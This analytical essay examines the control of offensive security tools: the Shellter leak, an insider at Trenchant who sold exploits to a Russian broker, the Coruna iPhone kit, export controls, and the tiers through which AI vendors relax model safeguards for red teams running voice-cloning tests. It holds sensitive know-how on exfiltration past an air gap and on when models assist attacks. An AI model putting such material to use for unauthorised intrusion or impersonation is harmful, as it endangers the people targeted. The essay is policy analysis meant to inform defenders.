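Revocation is the weakest control over software that has already left the seller. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers abuse Shellter Elite after software leak, vendor confirms* reports that the Shellter Project released an update after the leak but admitted it would not affect the leaked copy. Withholding updates still hinders someone who uses Shellter illegally, because security companies gradually learn to detect the old version. It would do much less to hinder a criminal who uses voice-cloning software, because clones made with an old version stay just as convincing to listeners.

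Expiry dates therefore matter more for voice-cloning software than for Shellter. A seller could issue a licence for the length of one engagement, and the software could stop generating speech when it expires. The limit would also have to apply to the finished clone, because a consultant who can export it and run it in another program could keep using it after the licence ends.

The seller could also make the software check with the seller's servers before each use, so that it could disable a stolen copy. But a fault on those servers could interrupt a test, and the seller would learn from the checks when its customers were working. Somebody may also remove the check. Criminals cracked Brute Ratel, another commercial testing tool, and gave it away in September 2022, according to Paganini (2025) in *Hackers weaponize Shellter red teaming tool to spread infostealers*. The Shellter Project plans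 to strengthen its copy protection, though it says that in 2025 someone passed on a licensed copy and nobody attacked the protection.

A leaked voice clone would also be harder to trace than leaked software. Elastic could read the licence date from the files it examined, but a fraudulent call usually leaves no files.

A hosted service solves several of these problems because the cloning software never leaves the vendor. A duty to notify would also achieve the most with a hosted service. If an investigator tells the vendor that a criminal is using a testing firm's account, the vendor can close it within minutes, whereas the Shellter Project could only withhold the next version from its customer. The drawback is that the vendor holds many people's voices in one place and may see the scripts for confidential tests.

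Neither arrangement ensures that the person whose voice is cloned has consented. By vetting a testing firm, a vendor learns about the firm, but not whether the finance director agreed to have her voice cloned for a particular job. A hosted vendor can ask for evidence of her agreement each time a customer creates a voice, although AI companies' access rules differ. A seller of local software can require consent in the licence and sue a customer that ignores it, but a criminal who obtains a leaked copy never agreed to the licence.

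### Small firms and free tools

Testers can reasonably object that vetting burdens honest small firms while criminals use free tools. Recorded Future found that of the 20 most common offensive tools, the majority are wholly or partly open source, and Metasploit, which has a free basic version, ranked second after Cobalt Strike. Nobody vets the people who download the free tools. Free voice-cloning software also exists, and NCC Group's researchers assumed that some criminals had already matched their real-time system.

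Vetting also takes up a larger share of a small firm's time than a large one's. Suppose each seller's check takes a customer two working days, regardless of the customer's size. A consultant who works alone for 220 days a year and needs five products would spend ten days on checks, nearly 5% of the year. A firm with fifty consultants that needs the same five products would spend less than 0.1% of its working time. Restrictions on where a company sells can exclude honest testers altogether, and some products also need government export permission, which is a separate procedure.

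But the Shellter case also counts against the objection. Criminals could have used the free version of Shellter, yet several groups adopted the restricted one within weeks of its release, presumably because it worked better. Cobalt Strike is still the most common tool in both Bridewell's and Recorded Future's counts, despite free alternatives. Vetting is worthwhile when a product gives criminals something they cannot easily get elsewhere. For ordinary voice-cloning software with an equally good free equivalent, vetting would mostly inconvenience testers.

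Even for the better products, it is not clear that longer questionnaires would prevent leaks. The company that leaked Shellter had passed the seller's checks, and criminals had its copy almost immediately. A seller would learn more by asking where the customer will install the software and who can copy it, which a lone consultant can answer in a few minutes. Sellers could also accept one another's checks, so that a small firm would go through the process only once. Marking each copy and issuing shorter licences would add very little work for the customer and, unlike vetting, would still have some effect after a leak.

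## The Trenchant thefts and the trade in exploits

The Shellter Project vetted and licensed its customers, but Peter Williams needed no licence for the tools he stole because he worked for the company that owned them. That company, Trenchant, is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and builds exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams, who became its general manager during those years, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker.

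Trenchant is closer to an arms supplier than to a testing firm, and its tools were worth far more than anything a red team keeps after a test call to a help desk. But it guarded them more strictly than most testing firms could guard a voice clone, and one employee still stole them. The case also provides unusually good evidence of how the exploit trade works, because prosecutors described in court the contracts that Williams signed.

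### A portable drive and a false name

Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the equivalent of the US National Security Agency, before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, reports from court documents that in April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor, contacted Operation Zero and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency.

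Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to his own computer, where he removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant before sending it to the broker. The licence date in the leaked copy of Shellter had helped Shellter's maker find the customer responsible, but such a mark offers little protection against an insider who knows where to look for it.

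He signed a separate contract for each tool, including one in December 2023 that promised him $2 million. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, and he received $1.3 million of that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The loss to Trenchant is less certain. Prosecutors put it at $35 million, which matches the estimate Williams gave the FBI of what two of the tools were worth. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, Zero Day reports. The total, $11.3 million, is less than a third of what prosecutors had sought. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so nobody outside the case can tell which figure is more accurate.

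Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The government had requested nine years.

Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that Williams had picked those he thought least likely to cause harm. Nobody can check the claim about harm while the tools remain secret. The lawyer also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew the broker would resell the tools to the Russian government. This argument is hard to accept, because the broker publicly advertised that government as a customer. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US attorney in Washington said that foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims, but she named none (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor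 Pleads Guilty*).

### The controls that failed

An air gap keeps out intruders who attack over the internet but doesn't stop an employee with a hard drive, and Trenchant evidently had no other barrier that did. Zetter explains in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams also had "super user" access, so he could see the activity logs as well as the tools. The public documents don't show that he altered any logs, but he was the person best placed to notice his own odd downloads.

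Trenchant learned from the FBI in October 2024, 30 months after the first sale, that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company then opened an inquiry and had Williams supervise the employee who conducted it. In November the inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to the London office for what he believed was a team-building exercise. Williams suspended him by video call, and the company later fired him. The developer learned from colleagues that Trenchant suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits, though he said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to them. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for what Williams had done.

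In June 2025 he also agreed to supply another tool for $500,000, and he sent it to the broker a few days before he met the FBI on 2 July. At that meeting he told the agents that a thief would probably have copied the code from the secure network to a phone or an external drive. On 6 August the agents showed him the contracts and the receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed.

The most avoidable mistake was letting a manager with full access supervise the search for the thief. After a leak, a firm should bring in an outside investigator and suspend the access of everyone who could have taken the material, including the people in charge. The firm can also prepare before any leak by requiring two people to approve each export from the store, blocking portable drives, and sending logs to a system that the store's administrators cannot change.

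A small testing firm will struggle with some of this, since its founder is often also its administrator and best tester. It could still send a copy of the log to an outside lawyer each week. That would stop the founder from quietly rewriting the record of who had opened the finance director's voice clone, though it would not prevent a theft.

Background checks and good pay would not have been enough to prevent the thefts. Williams had worked in intelligence for years and would probably have met the experience and reference requirements that European banks apply to testers. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the period of the thefts.

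### What exploit brokers promise

A researcher who finds a flaw in software can report it to the maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell an exploit for it. A broker tests the exploit, pays the researcher and sells it on, usually to an intelligence agency or a company that supplies one. The broker saves the researcher from having to find a buyer and the agency from having to deal with strangers. Neither side wants the maker to hear about the flaw, because a fix would make the exploit useless.

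In *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026), the US Treasury describes Operation Zero as a St Petersburg company, active since 2021, that offers millions of dollars for exploits and does not disclose them to the affected developers. In September 2023 it advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for certain phone exploits.

#### Choosing customers

Brokers usually claim to sell only to customers they have approved, which for some means Western governments. Operation Zero says it sells only to customers from non-NATO countries, but this rule doesn't restrict what they do with the exploits. When the Treasury sanctioned the company, it also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang who had previously worked with Operation Zero.

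Careful brokers can also misjudge a customer. Emails leaked in 2015 showed that Netragard, an American broker, had sold an exploit to Hacking Team, an Italian company whose spyware customers included repressive governments. Hacking Team was based in a friendly country, but its customers decided whom to spy on. Netragard closed its exploit business soon after the leak.

These professed rules cover buyers, but the Trenchant case called for a check on the seller. Zetter found nothing to show whether Operation Zero knew who John Taylor was or that he was selling his employer's property. A broker that required proof of ownership might have turned him away, but it would have lost a supplier of excellent exploits. Some honest researchers also want anonymity, which gives brokers a respectable excuse for not asking sellers for proof.

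#### Payment by instalments

Exploits can stop working overnight, so buyers spread out the payments. Operation Zero paid Williams an initial sum after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. For the $500,000 tool, he was to receive $300,000 first and two later payments of $100,000. In another contract, he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

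Paying in instalments also gives the seller a reason to be discreet. If he sells the same exploit to five other buyers, it is more likely that one of them will use it carelessly. The product's maker may then find the flaw, and his remaining payments would stop. But instalments do not restrain the buyer, who has a working copy from the first day.

#### Exclusivity and resale

A buyer can pay extra for exclusivity, which bars the seller from offering the exploit to anyone else. Whether the buyer can pass the exploit on matters more to the public, and a seller has almost no way to check whether it has done so. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams recognised code he had written being used by a South Korean broker. Operation Zero may have resold it, but the documents do not establish how the code reached South Korea.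 Williams sold Operation Zero at least one more tool after recognising the code.

The Treasury is firmer about resale and says that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it does not name. Neither sale would necessarily have broken the company's own rule. South Korea is not in NATO, so a broker there would be an acceptable customer. That broker could then sell to a NATO government or a criminal gang, because a restriction on the first sale does not bind later buyers unless every contract down the chain repeats it and somebody enforces it.

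The American government has tried to make the resale business more costly. On the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury froze any American assets of Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies, and generally barred Americans from dealing with them. The State Department imposed further sanctions on Zelenyuk and two of his companies under a 2023 law on the theft of trade secrets. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) calls these sanctions the first use of that law.

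It is unclear how much the new sanctions will hurt a Russian company that avoids NATO customers. One of its sanctioned affiliates is in the United Arab Emirates, and the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) suggests that Zelenyuk set it up partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks. The new sanctions may do more to deter foreign banks and researchers from dealing with him.

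### Coruna's three groups of users

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), an account of what can happen to an exploit after its first owner loses control of it. It describes an iPhone hacking kit that three very different groups used within a year. The kit contained 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, for iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

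Attackers need a chain of exploits because no single flaw gives them control of a modern phone. When someone opened an infected web page, a hidden script checked that the device was a real iPhone, identified its model and software version, and loaded a matching browser exploit. Further exploits bypassed the phone's memory protections, escaped the browser's restricted area, and reached the core of the operating system. The attackers could then install any program they wanted.

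In February 2025 Google captured parts of an exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using in highly targeted operations. That summer it found the same exploit framework hidden in many Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and industrial suppliers. A suspected Russian espionage group was delivering it to selected iPhone users in one region.

By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the full kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners lived. The program the sites installed searched notes for bank details and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, and it had modules aimed at 18 wallet apps. In one place the criminals mistakenly used a test version, which exposed the developers' internal names for the exploits and the kit. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking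 tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the mobile security firm iVerify called the campaign the "first known mass iOS attack".

Google has strong evidence that the three groups used the same kit, because the script disguised text and numbers in the same unusual way each time and the exploits Google collected matched. Google does not know how the kit passed between the groups. It thinks the pattern "suggests an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits", which is plausible, but a theft or a shared supplier would also explain it.

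The age of the exploits shows why a second-hand market could work. Apple fixed the browser flaw that Google first identified on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google saw anyone exploit it. The fix was nearly two years old when the criminals began using the exploit. A spy who wants one particular official's messages may need an exploit that works on a fully updated phone, but thieves who target thousands of strangers can profit from one that its first owners have stopped using, because some of those strangers will not have installed their updates.

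Coruna does not appear to be an isolated case. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* describes another iPhone exploit chain that several surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers had used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

### Who wrote Coruna

Google does not name Coruna's developer. It reports that the exploits came with extensive notes in native English, which narrows the field only slightly.

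*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, who judges from the code that the Coruna kit is "very likely" American. He says it "bears the hallmarks" of modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. They spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss their work. The blog post introduces their account by saying that Coruna is "definitely of US origin". Two unnamed sources can't establish that, though they may well be right.

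The Russian security company Kaspersky compared Coruna's code with that of Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it exposed in 2023. Kaspersky (2026) found that one of Coruna's exploits for the core of the operating system is an updated version of one from that campaign, and is confident that the same author wrote both sets of exploits. Details of the flaws had long been public, so the use of the same flaws would have been weak evidence of a shared author. Shared code is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show who employed the author.

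It is unclear whether Williams had anything to do with Coruna's spread. The Justice Department has not said publicly what the eight components did, and Coruna had 23 exploits. If the former employees are right that Trenchant built Coruna, he is an obvious suspect, because he was selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker during the relevant years. Google's observations do not settle the question. The earliest user it saw was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian group, and Google does not say whether that company made the kit, bought it from Operation Zero, or did neither. Someone else could also have leaked the kit.

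### The Pall Mall code and its limits

Governments are the main customers for expensive exploits, so they could insist on better behaviour from their suppliers. This is the idea behind the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic initiative on commercial hacking tools that Britain and France began in 2024. In Paris in April 2025, more than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice for governments. Google also takes part.

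The code does not ban the purchase of exploits. It asks states to put their own use of hacking tools under legal rules and independent oversight, apply export controls, and use their buying power to reward responsible suppliers. It also asks them to protect legitimate security research, so that measures against spyware vendors do not catch people who look for flaws to fix them.

If the participating states acted on this, a government agency could refuse to buy from a broker that did not record where its exploits came from. That might eventually make stolen tools harder to sell, but mainly to those governments. Operation Zero seeks other customers, and Russia has not joined. The code also provides no inspectors and no penalty for participating states that ignore it.

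Britain and France have since turned to voluntary companion guidelines for the industry. These could help a supplier that wants government contracts and needs to know what its customers expect. They would have had less influence on a broker that advertises its independence from those customers, and no influence on an employee who used a false name.

For red teams, the process is useful mostly as a source of ideas. It deals with access to computers and treats authorised testing as a legitimate use of intrusive tools, so a firm could follow all of it and still clone a technician's voice without the technician's permission.

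### Export controls on intrusion tools

Export controls have more force, because breaking them can be a crime. The main international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each state puts the agreed list into its own law and decides which licences to grant. Russia is a member, so the members do not necessarily share the same aims.

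The list has dealt with "intrusion software" since 2013. To meet the definition, software must pass two tests:

- Somebody specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
- It extracts data from a computer or network-capable device, alters data on it, or changes the normal path of a program so that outside instructions can run.

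The list controls the systems and software that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The negotiators left that out to avoid making criminals of people who carried infected laptops across a border. A commercial toolkit for controlling compromised machines can therefore need a state licence, while the small program it installs on a machine does not, at least under these entries.

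The first version alarmed security researchers, who have to share details of attacks to stop them. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Disclosure means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it or coordinate the repair. The exemption covers a researcher in Munich who sends a working exploit to Apple, but not one who sells it to a broker that keeps it from Apple.

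#### The American exception

The United States adopted its version in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule created a licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which lets companies send the listed tools to most destinations without applying for a licence each time. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, many government customers in a longer list of countries, or some private customers in places such as China, though it does allow exports to those private customers for incident response and vulnerability disclosure.

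An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on an information system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This nearly makes client authorisation a requirement of export law. A testing firm's Chicago office can send its attack toolkit to colleagues in Munich for a test that the manufacturer has approved. But if the consultants know that the manufacturer does not own the target and that its owner has not agreed, they need to apply for a licence before sending the toolkit.

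Williams's lawyer told the court that Trenchant could sell its products to any customer without government permission. That may be true of some sales to allies, but it is doubtful for Russia. Since February 2022 the United States has required a licence to send listed technology there and has normally refused to grant one. Nobody outside the case can say exactly which rules applied without knowing what the tools were, and a tool made specially for intelligence work may fall under the stricter law on arms exports. Because Williams was charged with stealing trade secrets, the court did not have to decide which export rules applied.

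Export controls work on companies that have export departments and fear losing the right to trade. Williams did not intend to apply for a license. A licensing officer could have stopped Trenchant from shipping a tool to St Petersburg but had no way to notice an encrypted message that Williams sent as "John Taylor".

#### Licences to practise

A state can also license the testers themselves. Singapore has required penetration testing providers to hold a licence since 2022, and working without one is an offence. The regulator considers whether the people running the firm are fit for the work, and the firm must keep basic records of each engagement for at least three years.

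Unlike a client, the authority can look beyond a single test and take the licence away. But the mandatory records cover who did what for which client, so a regulator could read them all and still not know how many voice clones the firm had. The authority would learn much more if the licence required a current list of clones, with the date of each person's consent and the planned deletion date. This would add little burden for small firms, since their testers would need such a list anyway to delete the clones on time.

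### Whether a voice clone counts as intrusion software

A clone of the finance director's voice meets neither part of the Wassenaar definition. It runs on the testers' computer or a vendor's server, and only sound reaches the help desk. It does not hide from antivirus software on the agent's machine, extract data from the machine or make the machine run new instructions. If the agent resets a password, he does it himself, using the permissions his employer gave him.

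The closest case is a voice clone that fools the software a help desk uses to recognise callers. The definition limits "protective countermeasures" to techniques that ensure the safe execution of code, such as keeping a program in a restricted area of memory. This excludes voice recognition, even though it is a security measure in the ordinary sense. The clone would also fail the second test, because it supplies false input to a program that otherwise runs as its makers intended.

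Other parts of the same engagement could need a licence. Mandiant's testers used a cloned voice to persuade an administrator to run their program. If they controlled that program with a toolkit specially designed for the purpose, the toolkit might be on the list, but the cloned voice would not be.

European law goes somewhat further than Wassenaar by letting governments require a licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance" items if there is a risk that the buyer will use them for repression or serious human rights abuses. These items must be specially designed to monitor people covertly using data from information or telecommunication systems. A voice clone produces speech and does not gather data, so it does not seem to fit that definition either.

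A cloned call can open the same account as an exploit, but adding voice clones to the export control list would hardly affect criminals, because cloning software is already available in most countries. The licence requirement would, however, delay a testing firm with offices in Chicago and Munich. It would also do little to protect the people whose voices are cloned. Export officials consider where a tool is going and how it could affect national security or human rights, so they would have little reason to ask whether the finance director had agreed to the cloning.

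Data protection law already applies when a voice clone is sent across some borders. If the Munich office trains the model and sends it to Chicago, the firm is exporting personal data from the EU and needs to use one of the GDPR's legal mechanisms for such transfers. These rules are meant to protect the person whose data is being transferred, which makes them a better starting point than a list of weapons.

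### Why the market would not protect a voice

Exploit brokers have commercial reasons to be careful with their stock. Those reasons depend on features that voice clones mostly lack.

| | Exploit | Voice clone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From about $240,000 to $2 million in the Williams contracts whose prices are known | A few hours of work, or a subscription to a voice service |
| Exclusivity | Valuable, because each extra user makes discovery more likely | Hard to sell, because anyone with a recording can make another clone |
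| Shelf life | Full value until the maker learns of the flaw, and some value for as long as people delay updates | Usually years |
| Repair | One fix protects everyone who installs it | None for the voice, so each organisation has to change its own checks |

An exploit's owner loses money when it leaks. Trenchant's tools were worth less to its customers once other people had them, and a software maker will soon learn of an exploit that criminals spread across hundreds of websites. The tools' high price tempted Williams to steal them, but it also gave Trenchant good reason to pay for a separate network and the government good reason to investigate.

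A testing firm can cheaply replace a stolen clone. Its reputation might suffer if the leak became public, but the finance director bears most of the other harm, which the price of a clone does not reflect. Price is a particularly bad guide to harm when the clone is of a technician with no recordings online, because no broker would pay much for that clone even though it could do the most harm.

A dishonest consultant would find few buyers for a clone, so he would be more likely to use it himself, with the script and direct phone numbers from the test, than to sell it. He would need no broker and leave no contracts for the FBI to find. The firm therefore has to watch who uses a clone as well as who copies it. A log of all the speech the system generates would help, provided the consultants cannot edit it.

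Payment by instalments is the broker's practice most worth copying. Operation Zero held back part of the price until it knew the exploit still worked. A client could hold back a similar share of the testing fee until the firm has deleted the voice clone and sent the deletion record to both the client and the person whose voice was cloned. The firm might still have a hidden copy, but it would lose money if it forgot to delete the copies it knew about.

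## Access rules at ElevenLabs, Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts even after a test has started, whereas an exploit broker loses control of an exploit once it has sold it. To test the manufacturer's help desk, a firm might use ElevenLabs to clone the finance director's voice and a model from Anthropic or OpenAI to write the call script and build the program that the caller asks the help-desk agent to run.

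Anthropic and OpenAI both check security professionals before relaxing their models' safeguards. The checks cover the testers and the systems they attack in some detail, but neither company asks in its application instructions for evidence that an impersonated person has consented. Consent comes up only in the general acceptable-use rules, and it is hard to tell how those rules apply to an authorised red team.

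### ElevenLabs and the person whose voice it is

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated on 9 October 2026, covers the voice samples customers upload, the speech they generate and how they use it. It applies to customers who come through a reseller and to those who run the software on their own machines under an agreement. A failed attempt to break the policy also counts as a violation.

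Anyone who believes that a customer has used their voice without consent can report it to ElevenLabs on a dedicated form, and the company can remove content or close the account. The finance director could complain this way without going through her employer. But if the testers never told her about the clone and the help-desk agent suspected nothing, she may have no reason to complain until the debriefing, if she is invited to it.

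ElevenLabs considers the purpose and circumstances of a possible violation, so the testers could show it their contract and the rules of engagement. That might help them after a complaint, but they would still not know beforehand what they may do. ElevenLabs also reserves the right to require prior approval or extra safeguards for uses with heightened legal or safety risks, and a covert call in a real person's voice would very likely count as such a use. A cautious firm would describe the test to ElevenLabs, say that it has the finance director's written consent, and get a written answer before uploading anything.

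Government bodies, which ElevenLabs defines to include courts, must get its written approval before using the service. The approval covers only the services and uses that ElevenLabs specifies. A court system like Iowa's would therefore need approval before its own staff used the service to place a test call to a clerk's office. It is less clear whether a private firm would need approval to make the same call for the courts. The requirement also applies to customers who make the service "available" to a government body, but a tester who only delivers a report may not be doing that.

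Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in early 2025. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical check that the speaker had consented. They only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. This does little to stop a criminal, and an honest consultant may make the declaration wrongly because he believes the client's contract gives him that right. The test is well over a year old, so it may not describe ElevenLabs' current checks.

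A vendor can instead ask the speaker to read a short consent statement aloud, then compare that reading with the uploaded recording. If the testers have already asked the finance director, this takes her only a minute. A consultant working from a conference video, as Shapland did with ElevenLabs, would have to involve the speaker.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Claude models have safeguards that block some requests for help with computer attacks. Security professionals can apply to have these safeguards relaxed through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic used to offer one level of access, but it offers three under the terms of 6 October 2026.

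| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
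| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference.

#### What a testing firm has to prove

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have one of four credentials in its own name. It can be one of the bodies that assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or have a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw. It can also be a full member of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or hold a testing accreditation such as CREST.

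Some of these proofs are more demanding than others. An accreditation body will have looked at how the firm works. A credit for one flaw shows that somebody at the firm is good at finding bugs, but it shows little about where the firm stores recordings of a client's staff.

A smaller firm with none of the four main proofs can still qualify if its business registration is at least a year old and it publishes information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. These requirements are much less demanding than the five references and years of experience that European banks must look for. They still exclude a consultant who works alone, unless the consultant's company has one of the four main proofs. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

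Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In Iowa, having to confirm this might have led someone to ask whether the courts or the county had authority over the building. Anthropic does not list this confirmation among the proofs it asks of testing firms, although its usage policy exempts security testing only if the system's owner has authorised it. The firms that most often attack other people's systems therefore have to show the least about permission when they apply.

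#### Devices, logins and the 75-user limit

Applicants for Red Team Access have to attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, company accounts and devices they control. They also have to attest that they replace API keys (the codes programs use to log in) at least every seven days, limit outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Anthropic enforces some of the login settings in software but seems to rely largely on applicants' word for the background checks.

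Some of these controls could also protect voice clones. If a firm blocks unapproved outgoing traffic, a consultant will find it harder to send a clone to a personal account. But the controls apply to the people and devices that use Claude, and the clone may be stored on another machine or with another vendor.

The 75 users must belong to the team named in the application, and every administrator of the account counts towards the limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, all users lose the relaxed safeguards until the number comes down. After a leak, a short list of users would help investigators. But the limit does not restrict how many clients those users attack or how many executives they imitate.

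### Client work and client secrets

Red Team Access alone covers only work on the firm's own systems. Before using it for the manufacturer, the firm has to apply again, explain how its service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. In the category that suits most consultancies, the firm's staff use Claude and review the results, and the client never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval can lose its access.

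Anthropic approves a firm's penetration testing as a service rather than job by job. It does not have to review the firm's contract with the manufacturer, so it may not learn that the firm plans to imitate the finance director. In a European bank test, by contrast, the authority must approve the attack plan for each test.

Anthropic may still learn a good deal about the client from the firm's requests. It requires nearly everyone in the programme to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review what automated systems flag. Those systems are likely to flag a red team's requests because the team is asking for help with an attack. Anthropic staff might therefore read about a weakness in the manufacturer's network before the manufacturer learns of it.

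Customers that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, a testing firm has to assume that whatever it types exists in another copy that it cannot delete itself.

The PTES rule on sharing client data also applies to AI companies, so the contract should name the company and state how long it keeps the requests. Testers can also leave out details the model doesn't need. A script works just as well with "the executive" instead of the finance director's name, and testers can add the direct phone numbers later on their own machine. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, but a store of many red teams' attack plans would be an attractive target.

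### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has changed a good deal since the spring. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, described an ordinary level, a level for verified defenders, and a more permissive model offered in a limited preview. In its examples, the model for verified defenders wrote a demonstration exploit for a published flaw but declined to try it on a live system, while the more permissive model did try it on one.

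In August the company replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for testing and exploit research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an internal measure of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as helping to get around a login system. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model.

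OpenAI chose the requests behind these figures, which measure whether the model complied rather than how good its work was. But they show how much depends on the company's decision, since a red team that OpenAI places in the lower tier gets almost no extra help with this kind of work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading AI models.

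As of late 2026, OpenAI offers Daybreak Red only to approved organisations, apart from a few individuals with existing exceptions. Its newer GPT-6 Cyber model requires further approval. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue with an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI does not publish as detailed a list of acceptable proof as Anthropic does, so a small testing firm will find it harder to predict whether OpenAI will approve it.

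#### Whether a consultancy can use it for clients

OpenAI's rules on client work are less clear than Anthropic's. Approved users may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. But OpenAI also limits Daybreak to "approved internal use only" and bars customer-facing workflows. A consultant who uses the model at her own desk to attack the manufacturer's network seems to meet the first condition. It is unclear whether she meets the second, because the work is for a customer, though the customer never uses the model.

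OpenAI refers companies with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme. According to Axios, the programme lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models in their work with customers. Large firms therefore have a clear way to get access for client work, but a three-person testing firm should get OpenAI's answer in writing before relying on its own reading of "internal".

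Daybreak does not exempt customers from data retention by default, so the precautions for client secrets at Anthropic apply here as well.

### Permission to attack and permission to imitate

Suppose the firm has Red Team Access, approval for client work and the manufacturer's signature, and asks Claude to write a script in which the finance director begs the help desk for a new password. The relaxed safeguards may let the request through, but Anthropic states that its usage policy applies in full in every tier. Under that policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation. It would also be unwise to treat an answer as permission.

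Anthropic's *Usage Policy* deals with deception in several places, only some of which make an exception for authorised testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, take a different approach.

| Rule | What the company bans | Exception stated in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer intrusion | Unauthorised access, including through social engineering | Testing that the system's owner has authorised, or that falls within a bug bounty |
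| Anthropic, surveillance | Tracking people without their consent, among other things | Authorised security research, within limits |
| Anthropic, fraud | Content for phishing, social engineering or malware | None |
| Anthropic, disinformation | Impersonating real people to mislead audiences about who is speaking | Clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |
| OpenAI, likeness | Using someone's voice in ways that could confuse authenticity | The person's consent |
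| OpenAI, deception | Deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation | None |

#### Two readings of Anthropic's policy

The testers can argue that the ban on social engineering is aimed at criminals, because it appears under a heading about fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, and an authorised test with a debriefing is none of these. The same list bans content for malware, although Anthropic approves firms for Red Team Access so that they can develop offensive tools. If the list applied literally to authorised testers, Anthropic would be forbidding work it had approved.

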